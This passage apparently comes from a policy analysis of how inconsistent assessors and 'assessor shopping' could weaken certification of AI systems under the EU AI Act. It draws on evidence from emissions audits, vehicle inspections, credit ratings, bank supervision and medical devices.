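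This system already had safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its licence for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. For most plants, the average price was less than the estimated cost of a proper audit. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Duflo and colleagues consider the strong price competition consistent with auditor shopping.

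The trial covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. Half continued to hire their own auditors. The other half entered a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements.
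- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate these visits showed them to be.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely put the plant within the legal limit. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Many auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. In response, plants cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties once the regulator had accurate reports.

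The trial is very good evidence that assessors report differently when the companies they assess no longer choose and pay them. But the researchers tested the four changes together, so they could not separate their effects. Assigning auditors at random might have achieved little without the repeat measurements, and non-experimental evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. The trial did not track whether plants under the old system had switched from strict auditors to lenient ones, so it is better evidence of pressure on auditors than of shopping.

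### Vehicle inspections in New York and Chile

In many places, private garages test whether cars meet emissions limits, and drivers choose the garage. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million such tests from New York State between 2007 and 2010. Garages could not compete on the price of a test because the state fixed it, and most hoped to sell repairs to the same customers later. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to that garage the following year.

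Each additional test station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by just under 0.1 percentage points, from an average of 93%. That means about one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead. An effect this small could easily have another cause, even though the researchers allowed for each car's make, model, age, mileage and location. The differences between groups make their explanation more convincing:

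| Group | Change in pass rate for each extra nearby station (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Model years 1996–2000 | +0.25 |
| Model years 2001 and later | About 0 |
| Established stations | +0.07 |
| Stations in their first year | +0.29 |
| Ordinary cars | +0.11 |
| Luxury cars | No clear effect |
| Stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles | No increase |

The test reads fault codes from the car's computer, and a mechanic can erase those codes shortly beforehand. The rules made this easier with cars from before 2001, the cars for which competition mattered. Competition did not matter for stations with no outside customers to lose, or for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations. New stations, which needed customers most, responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones.

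The effect was much larger in Chile. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) studied more than 50 local markets, about half of which had a single inspection company. Between 2013 and 2024 the government added competitors to 13 of these markets. The researchers used 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old to compare the same vehicles and companies before and after a rival arrived.

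A new rival raised a vehicle's chance of passing at an existing company by nearly 10 percentage points. On the emissions test alone, the pass rate rose from 90% to about 95%, so the stations rejected about half as many polluting vehicles as before. The increase was largest where one company had previously had no competitors, and further rivals added little. This may explain the small effect in New York, where most garages already faced plenty of competition. When Barahona and colleagues applied Bennett and colleagues' method to Santiago, which also has several competing companies, they found almost no effect either.

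Air pollution rose by about 20% in the markets that gained a competitor, which suggests that companies were passing more dirty vehicles, not just failing fewer good ones. The pollution figure is less secure than the pass rates, because the government mostly added competitors where the number of vehicles was growing, and more traffic also means more pollution. But traffic growth would not explain why the same car became more likely to pass at the same company. Pass rates also began to rise about six months before the rival opened, as if companies were already building a reputation for easy inspections.

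Inspections became 26% quicker after a rival station arrived. Barahona and colleagues could not tell whether the stations had become more efficient or less careful, so even good data may not distinguish shopping for speed from shopping for leniency.

Chilean inspections cover safety as well as emissions, and safety pass rates also rose, but the researchers found no effect on accidents. One explanation is that drivers have their own reasons to repair bad brakes, regardless of the inspection result, whereas exhaust mostly harms other people. If so, AI providers will be most tempted to seek a lenient assessor when their customers do not suffer from the system's mistakes. A hospital that buys poor diagnostic software may soon notice and complain, but a retailer that buys face recognition may care much less about errors that affect innocent passers-by.

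### Credit ratings

Companies that issue bonds usually choose and pay the agencies that rate them. Bennett and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Becker and Milbourn, which found that ratings rose when a third large agency entered the market. Similarly, more competition led to more lenient verdicts in the vehicle inspections.

Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, offer a closer parallel to inconsistent verdicts. They compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. The agencies may have had other reasons to disagree, but it is harder to see why those reasons would become stronger as the client became more valuable.

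These studies show that competition and fees can influence ratings. They provide less evidence on whether bond issuers turned down a harsher agency, which would be shopping in the strict sense. Some regulators have still treated payment as part of the problem. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the rating agencies requiring clients to pay for ratings upfront. An agency that has already been paid has less to lose from giving an unwelcome rating, although the client can still go elsewhere next time.

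### Medicines agencies and notified bodies

A company seeking to license a medicine in several EU countries can choose the reference member state, whose agency earns a fee for the first assessment. The sociologists John Abraham and Graham Lewis argued in *Regulating Medicines in Europe* (2000) that agencies compete for this work, and that depending on industry fees gives them a reason to please companies. They were mainly describing a motive, and an agency can attract applications by being fast and well organised without lowering its standards.

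The other evidence mostly suggests that companies choose for ordinary business reasons. EY's study for the European Commission found that companies like the mutual recognition and decentralised procedures because they can select the countries, which they generally do on commercial and reimbursement grounds. But choosing where to sell a medicine is different from choosing which agency should assess it first. Companies do favour a handful of agencies, but this may be because those agencies have more staff and experience.

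A lenient reference member state is also less useful than a lenient notified body, because the other agencies can object. Even if companies had chosen Denmark because they expected an easy assessment, the choice would often have helped them little, since most of Denmark's disputed applications failed. A company can improve its chances more by leaving out the countries it expects to object, and Ebbers and colleagues suspected that some companies did this.

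Device manufacturers need only one certificate, so they have more to gain from shopping. Undercover reporters with a fictitious hip implant heard sales pitches that are good evidence that some bodies competed on speed, price or flexibility, but the reporters were not real manufacturers. BSI said that clients arriving from other bodies had shown it how unevenly those bodies applied the rules. This is evidence that manufacturers switched bodies, but not that they switched to more lenient ones, since BSI presumably considered itself stricter than the bodies these clients had left.

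The Commission's surveys do not follow individual manufacturers from one notified body to another. To detect shopping, a researcher would need to know which devices one body had refused or questioned at length, and whether another body later certified them without better evidence. Regulators could collect this information more easily than outsiders. Until someone does, shopping for notified bodies is a reasonable suspicion, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for shopping among car inspectors.

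### The EU's rules on repeat applications

The AI Act requires a provider to declare that no other notified body has the same application, which prevents it from applying to several bodies at once and using whichever certificate arrives first. Article 45 also requires notified bodies to tell one another which approvals and certificates they have refused, suspended or withdrawn, so a second body should know about an earlier refusal.

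Device law goes further. Article 53 of the Medical Device Regulation requires a manufacturer to tell a new notified body about any earlier refusal and any application it withdrew before a decision. The body that received the withdrawn application must also report the withdrawal to the other notified bodies. If a manufacturer changes body after certification, Article 58 requires it to agree with the new body and, where practicable, the old one on matters such as the transfer of documents and the date the old certificates become invalid.

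The rule on withdrawals matters because notified bodies refuse few applications, and a company that expects to fail can withdraw before the body decides. The device rules should also cover AI-based medical devices. For a biometric system assessed under the AI Act's own procedure, Article 45 covers refusals but not applications that the provider withdraws.

None of these rules covers informal enquiries. Before applying to any notified body, a provider can ask several about their fees, timetables and the evidence they usually expect. Some of this is useful, because a company should not discover after a year that its assessor has never examined a similar product. But if a body says it seldom asks for a new clinical study, the provider learns something about how strict that body is without making an application it would later have to declare.

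The rules also cover individual applications, while clients often come back with other products. If a company obtains a certificate after a long and demanding review and then takes its next system to a different body, it has no refusal or withdrawal to disclose. The first body still loses a client, as the New York garages did when owners whose cars had failed stayed away the following year.

The meaning of "the same application" could also cause difficulties, because the provider need not be the company that developed the system. After a refusal, a developer might let another company sell the system under a new name and apply to a different notified body. A careful notified body would ask where the system came from, but the declaration alone might not reveal it.

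The second body is still free to disagree with the first after disclosure, and it should be, because the first refusal may have been a mistake and the provider needs a way to get it corrected. A sensible second body would ask for the reasons behind the refusal and, if it reached a different conclusion, explain why. But a body keen to win the client may treat the disclosure as a formality.

Supervisors could also expose a lenient assessor. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), requires national authorities to audit each notified body on site at least once a year, watch its staff at work in manufacturers' factories and review some of its assessments. An authority in another country can also question a notified body about a particular assessment, and the body must reply within 15 days. But each authority mainly monitors the bodies in its own country,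 and it may not know that an applicant came from a stricter body abroad.

### Does a shortage of assessors prevent shopping?

Some would reply that providers will have little choice because there will be too few assessors. A notified body with more applicants than it can take has no need to be lenient, since it can replace any client that a demanding review drives away. Device manufacturers already face long waits, and AI providers may likewise be glad to find any notified body that will take their applications.

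This is a good reason to expect less shopping in the first years of the AI Act. But a lack of spare capacity protects assessors from pressure, rather than a small number of competitors. In Chile, pass rates rose sharply when the number of companies in a market went from one to two. Two notified bodies with spare capacity might therefore compete on leniency more than ten with long waiting lists.

The shortage of notified bodies will also ease if the EU succeeds in adding more, and the new ones will need clients. In New York, recently opened stations responded most strongly to competition, and in Chile existing companies became more lenient even before their rivals opened. Notifying authorities might therefore pay particular attention to bodies in their first years and to older bodies that have started to lose clients.

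Large providers may have a choice even during a shortage. A company that expects to certify 20 products brings more business to a notified body than a start-up with one, so it might get an earlier slot or a more lenient assessor. A shortage also makes speed more valuable. If two bodies offer the same certificate and one asks half as many questions, a start-up running out of money will be tempted to choose the quicker one, even if it doesn't want to evade the rules.

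### Assigning assessors

The Gujarat trial suggests a more direct remedy, which is to stop providers from choosing their assessor. Each provider could apply to a public office, which would pick a notified body at random from those qualified to assess that kind of system. The provider would pay a fixed fee into a pool, and the body would be paid from the pool whatever its verdict. The office would have to operate at EU level, because a provider unhappy with a national lottery could otherwise apply in another member state. The AI Act would also need amending, since it lets most providers choose their notified body.

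Random assignment would keep weak products from collecting at the most lenient bodies, and strict bodies would not lose clients for being strict. Assessors would still disagree, and providers assigned to a strict one would complain with some justification. With enough cases, the bodies would also assess similar mixes of products, so a large difference in their refusal rates would probably reflect a difference in strictness.

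The repeat measurements would be harder to copy for AI systems. A second visit to a factory can show whether an auditor's emissions reading was roughly right. But when an assessor judges that an AI system's training data are "sufficiently representative", a second assessor may disagree without proving the first one wrong. Paying assessors for agreeing with a colleague could teach them to guess the usual answer instead of looking for unusual faults. It would be safer to reward them for finding faults the office had planted in test files, or for reporting error rates that another laboratory could reproduce.

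Providers would also lose from a lottery, which might send unusual software to a body that is formally qualified but has never assessed anything like it. A slow body would have less reason to improve if it received the same number of clients anyway. The office could limit both problems by matching systems to narrow fields of expertise and sending less work to bodies that repeatedly miss deadlines.

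Barahona and colleagues propose a compromise for vehicle inspections, in which drivers are assigned to a station but can pay a "switching tax" to use another. In AI certification, a similar tax would let a provider with a strong practical reason change assessors. But a rich company with a weak product could also pay it, so the office might ask for reasons as well as money.

Barahona, Montero and Skorin would prefer to give each local market to a single company, so that companies compete for the contract in a public tender but not for individual drivers. Ireland, Portugal and Spain already have arrangements of this kind for vehicles. In the April 2026 version of their paper, they argue that only a single company per market can solve the problem. In a later version, *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities* (2026), they claim more modestly that this approach "proves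 effective in reducing approval rates". The evidence better supports the later claim, because Chile did not test random assignment. For AI, having one assessor for each type of product would also make that assessor's mistakes harder to notice.

### Outside auditors for American AI companies

The United States is about to give AI companies a fairly free choice of auditor. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to "hire an external auditor" by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This builds on an accord they signed with President Trump in September. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) write in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the auditor will assess whether each company's internal controls work, and that a committee of the company's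 board will evaluate the reports.

Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) notes that the accord names no auditors and is not legally binding. The word "hire" suggests that each company will choose and pay its own auditor, although the announcement does not specify who pays. There is no sign of random assignment, central payment or repeat checks like those in Gujarat.

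The auditors will also start without a common standard. Companies have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards for their controls, a month after they are due to hire the auditors, and there is no deadline for finishing the audits (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). A company could therefore influence the result both by writing the standard and by choosing who checks it. Auditors may differ widely in what they examine, and a large company can easily interview several before signing a contract.

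The benefit of a lenient verdict is less obvious than in Europe, because an American company does not need the auditor's approval to sell its model. A board that wants to know about dangerous faults might prefer a strict auditor. But a critical report could embarrass the company or help people who sue it, and with only six signatories, each client will be very valuable to an audit firm. These conditions could lead companies to shop for a lenient auditor, but no audits have yet shown whether they will.

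Some auditors want rules for their own industry. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network opinion piece, an auditor argues that a credible market would protect careful firms from being undercut by careless ones. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would probably gain from rules that favour accredited firms. Their concern is still plausible, since price competition in Gujarat pushed fees below the cost of an honest audit.

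States could create a stronger incentive to shop for a lenient assessor by attaching legal benefits to a pass. SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, proposed that the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and that certified developers receive some protection in lawsuits. If several such organisations competed for clients, a developer would gain a legal advantage from finding one that would certify it. The state would then have much more reason to assign the certifier itself, or at least to recheck a sample of the certifier's work.

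## What do split verdicts do to safety?

Split verdicts are most dangerous when a product needs only one pass to be sold and the provider can choose the assessor. When every assessor must agree, few unsafe products reach the market, but some useful ones arrive late or not at all. There is little direct evidence that split verdicts cause harm. The best-known study found more safety alerts and recalls for medical devices approved first in the EU than for those approved first in the US, but it compared entire regulatory systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of split verdicts. Nobody seems to have measured how many injuries result from disagreement between European assessors.

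### How the decision rule changes the risk

Suppose three notified bodies wrongly pass 2%, 5% and 23% of unsafe systems, an average of 10%, and each passes 95% of sound ones. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one body makes the same mistake by another no more likely. The share of systems that reach the market then depends on the rule:

| Rule | Unsafe systems that pass | Sound systems that pass |
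|---|---|---|
| One body, assigned at random | 10% | 95% |
| One body, always the laxest | 23% | 95% |
| A pass from any of the three | 28% | Nearly 100% |
| Passes from at least two | 1.7% | 99% |
| Passes from all three | 0.02% | 86% |

Under random assignment, the differences between the bodies do not add to the number of unsafe systems on the market, because three identical bodies that each missed 10% would let through just as many. The danger increases when providers can choose their assessor. Going straight to the laxest body raises a provider's chance of getting an unsafe system approved from 10% to 23%. Trying all three raises it only to 28%, or 1 − (0.98 × 0.95 × 0.77).

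If all assessors were equally strict, providers would gain nothing by looking for the laxest one, but they could still gain by trying another after a rejection. If five assessors each independently passed 10% of unsafe systems, a provider that tried them all would get an unsafe system approved 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵).

Repeated attempts would probably succeed less often than this, because some faults are hard for anyone to find and so assessors' errors overlap. If the five bodies all missed the same 10% of unsafe systems, applying to all five would get no more of those systems approved than applying to one. The AI Act's rules on sharing refusals should also make a second body more careful.

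Providers with weak systems have the most reason to shop for a lenient assessor, though not all of them will, and the best evidence that firms do this comes from other markets. Imagine that 100 of 1,000 systems are unsafe. If providers choose among the three bodies without regard to strictness, about 10 unsafe systems will pass. If half the providers of unsafe systems go to the laxest body instead, 16 or 17 will pass, although only 5% of all providers have shopped.

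### The cost of refusing and delaying good products

If five assessors each pass 95% of sound systems and their errors are independent, all five will pass only 77% of them (0.95⁵). Suppose there are 900 sound systems and 100 unsafe ones, and each assessor wrongly passes 10% of the unsafe ones. A single assessor would pass 855 sound systems and 10 unsafe ones. Requiring all five to agree would reduce those numbers to about 696 and nearly zero. The stricter rule would therefore block 159 more sound systems to keep out about 10 unsafe ones, which is worthwhile only if an unsafe system does, on average, about 16 times as much harm as a sound one does good. That may be true of software that sets radiation doses, but probably not of software that suggests when a patient should come back for a check-up.

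Among medicines agencies the main cost is delay, since most disputed medicines are eventually licensed.

Delay can be worthwhile if someone uses the time to gather evidence. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, modelled this trade-off by comparing EU and US rules for medical devices. With more testing, doctors learned more about which products worked, but costs rose and products took longer to reach the market. Grennan and Town could not distinguish US policy from the best possible policy in their model, and concluded that the EU would have gained from more testing. In a summary on a London School of Economics blog, they wrote that trials should have been at least 16–17 months longer than the old EU rules required. The estimate comes from heart stents, small tubes that hold arteries open, and they warn against applying it too readily to other products.

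These benefits come from the extra evidence rather than the delay itself. If two assessors spend a year arguing over the wording of a product's instructions, patients wait just as long but nobody learns much about whether the product works.

An early approval may also help fewer patients than its date suggests. Drawing on research by Grennan and colleagues, Harvard researcher Thomas Hwang told the cardiology news site TCTMD that European doctors often wait for trial results before using a new device (*Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*). Hospitals might not wait as long to use software that they can install in an afternoon.

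Unpredictable verdicts can do harm before anyone submits a product. *Weighted Noise* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024) studied American bank examiners, who often disagree about how sound a bank is. Tougher examiners caused banks to raise capital and cut lending for years, and banks that expected unpredictable supervision sometimes cut lending in advance. A small AI company might similarly abandon a useful medical product because it cannot tell what its assessor will demand.

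### Why consistency is not accuracy

Assessors who always agree may all be making the same mistake. For example, five notified bodies might test face recognition software on the same set of photographs, which includes hardly anyone over 70. If the software worked badly for old people, all five would still pass it. Their verdicts would agree perfectly by Cohen's kappa, and nobody would have a reason to look again. If one body used its own photographs and refused the software, the split verdict would be the first sign of the fault.

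Independent errors are much easier to catch. Suppose each of the five bodies misses 10% of unsafe systems, independently of the others. If one passes an unsafe system, there is a 99.99% chance that at least one of the other four would refuse it. But under the AI Act nobody asks the other four, so Europe bears the risk of inconsistent assessors without the warning their disagreement could provide.

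American banking offers some evidence that this warning is useful. US law makes federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks, at fixed intervals of 12 or 18 months, and both rate the bank on the same scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) found that federal supervisors downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Where federal supervisors had been harsher than state ones, the bank was more likely to get into severe difficulty later. A gap one standard deviation wider went with a 40% higher likelihood of such difficulty.

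Complex banks might be both harder to rate and more likely to fail, which could produce the same pattern. The researchers controlled for how much the two supervisors had disagreed in either direction, and the result held. This suggests that the harsher verdict was often a valid warning. The researchers are cautious about whether leniency caused the trouble, because lenient supervisors were not assigned to states at random.

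Forbidding assessors to use their judgement in order to remove disagreement would also be a mistake. In *Weighted Noise*, examiners' ratings predicted a bank's later deterioration better than a simple model that used only hard financial data. But examiners gave nearly half the total weight to the quality of management, which is particularly subjective, and they disagreed about the weights even when they agreed about the bank's problems. Agarwal and colleagues found that moderate limits on how examiners weighted the subjective parts would have reduced disagreement and made the ratings more accurate. For AI, this suggests leaving assessors free to look for unusual faults while giving them firmer rules on how much each fault should count.

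### Devices approved first in the EU

*Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) is the study most often cited as evidence of harm. It covers 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received a CE marking between 2005 and 2010, and any safety alerts and recalls for them up to January 2016.

| | Approved first in the EU | Approved first in the US |
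|---|---|---|
| Devices | 232 | 77 |
| With a safety alert or recall | 62 | 11 |
| Share | 27% | 14% |

After adjusting for time, medical field, type of approval procedure and company size, the researchers found that devices approved first in the EU had 2.9 times the rate of alerts and recalls of those approved first in the US (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2). The interval is wide partly because only 11 of the US-first devices had a problem. The true difference could be fairly modest or very large, but chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

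Other explanations are harder to rule out. The EU-first group includes 103 devices that had not been approved in the US, and some of their makers may have known that the evidence would not satisfy American regulators. Hwang and colleagues included a separate term for these devices in their models, which helps but cannot account for every difference in quality. Companies may also launch their most experimental products in Europe first. A device launched first in the US may reach Europe only after its maker has found and corrected early faults.

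Alerts and recalls also don't measure injuries directly, because a careful manufacturer may recall a device before anyone is hurt, while a careless one does nothing.

Most importantly, the study treats all the notified bodies as one group. Even if Europe's lower requirements caused every extra recall, the bodies might have applied those requirements identically. The study provides reasonable evidence that approving devices sooner and on less evidence carries a risk, but almost none about split verdicts.

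*Market of First Launch for High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* (Kadakia, Lalani and colleagues, 2024), the closest later comparison, covers 230 devices that the FDA approved between 2013 and 2023. After FDA approval, 31.5% of the 184 devices launched first abroad were recalled, compared with 19.6% of the 46 launched first in the US. The difference is in the same direction as in earlier studies, although the paper's discussion mistakenly describes those studies as finding greater risks for US-first devices.

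It is not a true replication. Kadakia and colleagues did not adjust the recall rates for other differences, and they left out devices that never won American approval. US-first launches also rose from 2 in 2013 to 12 in 2023, so those devices had less time on average to be recalled. There were only 46 of them, so a gap this large would arise by chance more than one time in ten if there were no real difference.

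Recall rates can also mislead as a measure of strictness. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) examined 28,556 American devices. Devices that went through the FDA's stricter procedure were recalled at 2.7 times the rate of those that went through the easier one, and their rate of the most serious recalls was 7.3 times as high. The stricter procedure is for the most dangerous devices, such as pacemakers. Similarly, a strict notified body that certifies pacemakers will probably see more recalls than a lax one that certifies hearing aids.

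### A study that could link strictness to harm

If products were assigned to assessors at random, researchers could separate an assessor's strictness from the product's risk. Economists call this a leniency design. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) explains the method using American patents, where the assignment of applications to examiners within a specialist group is close to random.

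For example, suppose a strict and a lenient notified body are each randomly assigned 1,000 applications. The strict one approves 800 products and the lenient one 900. Over the next five years, users report serious incidents with 24 of the strict body's products (3%) and 40 of the lenient body's (4.4%). Because the applications were similar, the lenient body's 100 extra approvals account for the 16 extra products with incidents. The products that only the lenient body would have approved therefore had an incident rate of 16%, even though the two bodies' overall rates differ by only 1.4 percentage points.

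This calculation rests on three conditions:

- Chance, or something close to it, must decide which body gets which product.
- The body must affect later incidents only by approving or refusing the product.
- The lenient body must approve everything that the strict one would approve.

European certification fails the first condition because manufacturers choose their notified body. It also fails the second because a body may ask a question that leads the manufacturer to fix a fault, or restrict the product's use to keep it away from vulnerable patients. If manufacturers were assigned to bodies at random, researchers could still compare incidents per application between bodies, but they could not attribute the whole difference to the extra approvals.

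Pattern noise makes the third condition doubtful too, because each body will approve some products that the other would refuse. A body may also approve more products because it is less skilled, rather than because its standard is lower. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite research on radiologists in which differences in skill accounted for about 40% of the differences in leniency. A regulator can tell a tolerant assessor to apply a higher standard, but an unskilled assessor needs training.

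According to *The Patent Lottery* (2026), Frakes and Wasserman showed that promoted patent examiners spend less time on each application and grant more patents, and that the additional patents are of below-average quality. But each application goes to one examiner, so researchers cannot observe what another would have decided.

*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) is a good model for the missing study. It uses the rotation between federal and state supervisors, which left some American banks with a stricter supervisor, more or less by chance, when the 2008 financial crisis began. Those banks recognised more losses and paid smaller dividends. They were also 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, compared with an overall failure rate of 3.4%.

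Strict supervision was not necessarily harmful. Supervisors usually decide when to close a failing bank, and the strict ones closed weak banks about a year sooner, which reduced the cost to the deposit insurer. But banks under stricter supervision also lent less, including types of loan that had lower default rates in the crisis. A study of notified bodies should likewise record what patients lose from refusals and delays. It should also count injuries or device failures reported by hospitals, because a strict assessor may prompt more recalls just by checking devices more closely.

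The closest work on devices concerns factory inspections. Citeline's *BFFs With FDA* reports that the risk of a recall rose by 21% when the same FDA investigator inspected a company a second time, and by 57% after a third visit. The researchers suspected that investigators who knew a company well became less thorough. The finding concerns familiarity rather than differences between assessors, but it is relevant to notified bodies, which may inspect the same client for many years.

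European authorities could test whether stricter verdicts are justified while still letting manufacturers choose their notified body. They could send a random sample of approved files to a second body for a confidential review with no legal effect, then follow the products for several years. If the products that the second body would have refused had serious incidents more often than the rest, its stricter verdicts would have been at least partly right.

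The sample would need to be large. Suppose 10% of products received split verdicts, and serious incidents occurred with 15% of those products and 5% of the others. With 300 products, only 30 would have split verdicts, and a study could easily miss the difference by chance. About 1,000 products would probably be enough. Collecting that many is feasible for medical devices but would take much longer for AI systems assessed under the Act's own procedure.

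### What the EU device database can provide

EUDAMED, the EU's database of medical devices, now holds the data on assessors that such a study would need, but not yet the data on incidents. Its first four modules became compulsory on 28 May 2026, according to MedTech Europe's *EUDAMED reaches a major milestone* (2026). One records notified bodies and their certificates. Notified bodies must also enter applications they refused or manufacturers withdrew, according to a BSI brochure (2026). The Irish regulator HPRA's page *Mandatory use of EUDAMED modules for medical devices* gives a deadline of 28 May 2027 for entering certificates issued before the module became compulsory.

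This is a considerable improvement on an earlier attempt described in *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*. Researchers asked the manufacturers of 192 devices withdrawn or recalled in Britain for details that included the name of the body that had approved each one, and only four manufacturers supplied them.

Incident reports go in a separate module. In December 2025, BSI expected the Commission to declare it functional in the third quarter of 2026. Modules become compulsory about six months after the official notice, so even on that timetable manufacturers would not have to use this one before early 2027. Researchers would then need several more years of reports.

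A researcher who compared all the devices in the database would also overestimate how often older ones fail. Osborne Clarke notes that a device with no units left to sell on 28 May 2026 does not have to be registered unless a safety action arises later, so such devices will enter the database only if something goes wrong.

Even with a complete database, researchers would lack random assignment and the confidential files that show how good each manufacturer's evidence was. Authorities can see those files, so they could get around the lack of access by running the study themselves.

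### What is different about AI

A mistaken approval of AI software can affect many places at once, because a company can switch on a newly certified product in hundreds of hospitals on the same day. Surgeons implant a new model of artificial hip one patient at a time, so they may learn of early failures before most patients have received it.

Suppose one certified system in ten has a serious fault. If 50 hospitals each buy a different system, about five will have a faulty one. If all 50 buy the same system, there is a 10% chance that every hospital has the fault. The average is five hospitals in both cases, but sharing one system risks much greater harm. It also makes a fault harder to notice, because no hospital has a different system to compare with its own.

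On the other hand, a company can correct software everywhere within hours, while a patient with a faulty hip implant may need another operation. Fast correction helps only once someone has found the fault. If software overlooks a tumour, the patient may not learn of it for a year or more, and by then the same software may have read millions of scans.

A product that was safe may not be safe after an update. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* (Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues, 2023) covers 373 American devices and more than 10,700 changes to them that the FDA later approved. Each additional change per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall. The changes may not have caused the recalls, since popular devices might be both modified and recalled more often. About two thirds of the changes were to manufacturing processes, so the 28% figure is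 a poor guide to AI. Still, software design was the main cause of 11% of the recalls.

AI companies can update their products far more often than device makers change a factory process. If an assessor has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous fault in each faulty update, and its errors are independent, there is a 41% chance that it will approve at least one of five such updates. A provider that tries five such assessors with one unsafe system has the same chance of approval, but with updates the risk arises even if the provider keeps the same assessor and doesn't intend to evade the rules.

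Assessors may also disagree about which updates to a learning system need a new assessment, since the AI Act exempts changes planned at the start. One notified body might accept a broad plan that covers years of retraining, while another insists on narrow limits. Both could approve the same first version, but after a year only the second body's client might have needed another assessment.

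## What do split verdicts do to trust in certificates?

A certificate is worth less if providers can try several assessors, or if buyers cannot tell strict assessors from lax ones. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the loss, but there is little evidence on how people react in practice. Findings are mixed on whether labels raise trust in AI, and nobody seems to have tested how buyers respond when two assessors contradict each other. The PIP breast implant scandal, which led to Europe's best-known loss of confidence in certificates, involved a failed check rather than a split verdict.

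### Whose trust is at stake

Hospitals and other buyers use certificates to choose AI systems, but they can also run their own tests or ask other customers. Patients and people who walk past a face recognition camera usually can't do either. They rarely see a certificate, so their trust probably depends more on whether they have heard of a scandal.

National authorities must let certified systems into their markets, but an authority that distrusts foreign certificates may start checking those systems itself. Honest providers also need customers to believe the certificates, because they pay for assessments partly so that customers can distinguish them from careless competitors.

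Ideally, people would trust a certificate about as much as it deserves, so lower trust is not always worse. The women who received PIP implants, for example, would have been better off trusting the CE marking less.

### What a certificate is worth

In the earlier example, an assessor passes 95% of 900 sound systems and 10% of 100 unsafe ones. It certifies 865 systems, of which 10, or about 1.2%, are unsafe. A buyer who insists on a certificate therefore cuts the risk of buying an unsafe system from 10% to about 1.2%.

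If every provider may try up to five such assessors, whose errors are independent, nearly all 900 sound systems will eventually pass, but so will about 41 of the unsafe ones. The unsafe share of certified systems rises to about 4.4% (41/941), although no assessor has become less careful. In practice, overlapping errors and the rules on sharing refusals would probably keep the figure lower.

Differences in strictness cause a further problem. Consider again the three bodies that wrongly pass 2%, 5% and 23% of unsafe systems. The table shows what share of their certificates would go to unsafe systems, first if providers ignore strictness and then if half the providers of unsafe systems deliberately choose the laxest body:

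| Body | Unsafe share if providers ignore strictness | Unsafe share if half the unsafe ones go to the laxest body |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Middle | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Laxest | 2.6% | 5.1% |
| All certificates | 1.2% | 1.9% |

A buyer can identify the notified body from the number beside the CE marking but cannot tell how strict that body is. Refusal rates would not show this either, because they depend on who applies. The buyer must therefore treat every certificate as carrying the average risk, 1.9% in the last column. A hospital that expects an unsafe system to cost it €1 million should value any certified system about €19,000 below one certain to be safe. For a system certified by the strictest body, the fair discount would be only about €1,200.

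The failures of lax bodies thus hurt the clients of strict ones. Some of these clients may decide that a demanding review isn't worth the money and move to an easier body, even though their products are sound. Strict bodies would then lose business, which could push them to relax their standards.

### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold around a million substandard breast implants worldwide between 2001 and 2010, according to Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024). Its notified body, the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, first approved PIP's quality management system in 1997. After EU law moved breast implants into the highest risk class, PIP also had to submit its design, which TÜV Rheinland certified 19 days later, in March 2004.

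The file specified an approved silicone gel from the supplier Nusil, but PIP had begun using an unapproved industrial silicone in October 2002. The Bundesgerichtshof's *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (2020), a ruling by Germany's highest civil court, describes how PIP switched production back to the approved gel before each announced audit and hid all signs of the industrial one. PIP deceived French inspectors the same way until March 2010, when they found the substitution. The industrial gel could cause inflammation and the implants could rupture early, so health authorities in several countries advised women to have them removed as a precaution. French courts later convicted PIP's managers of fraud.

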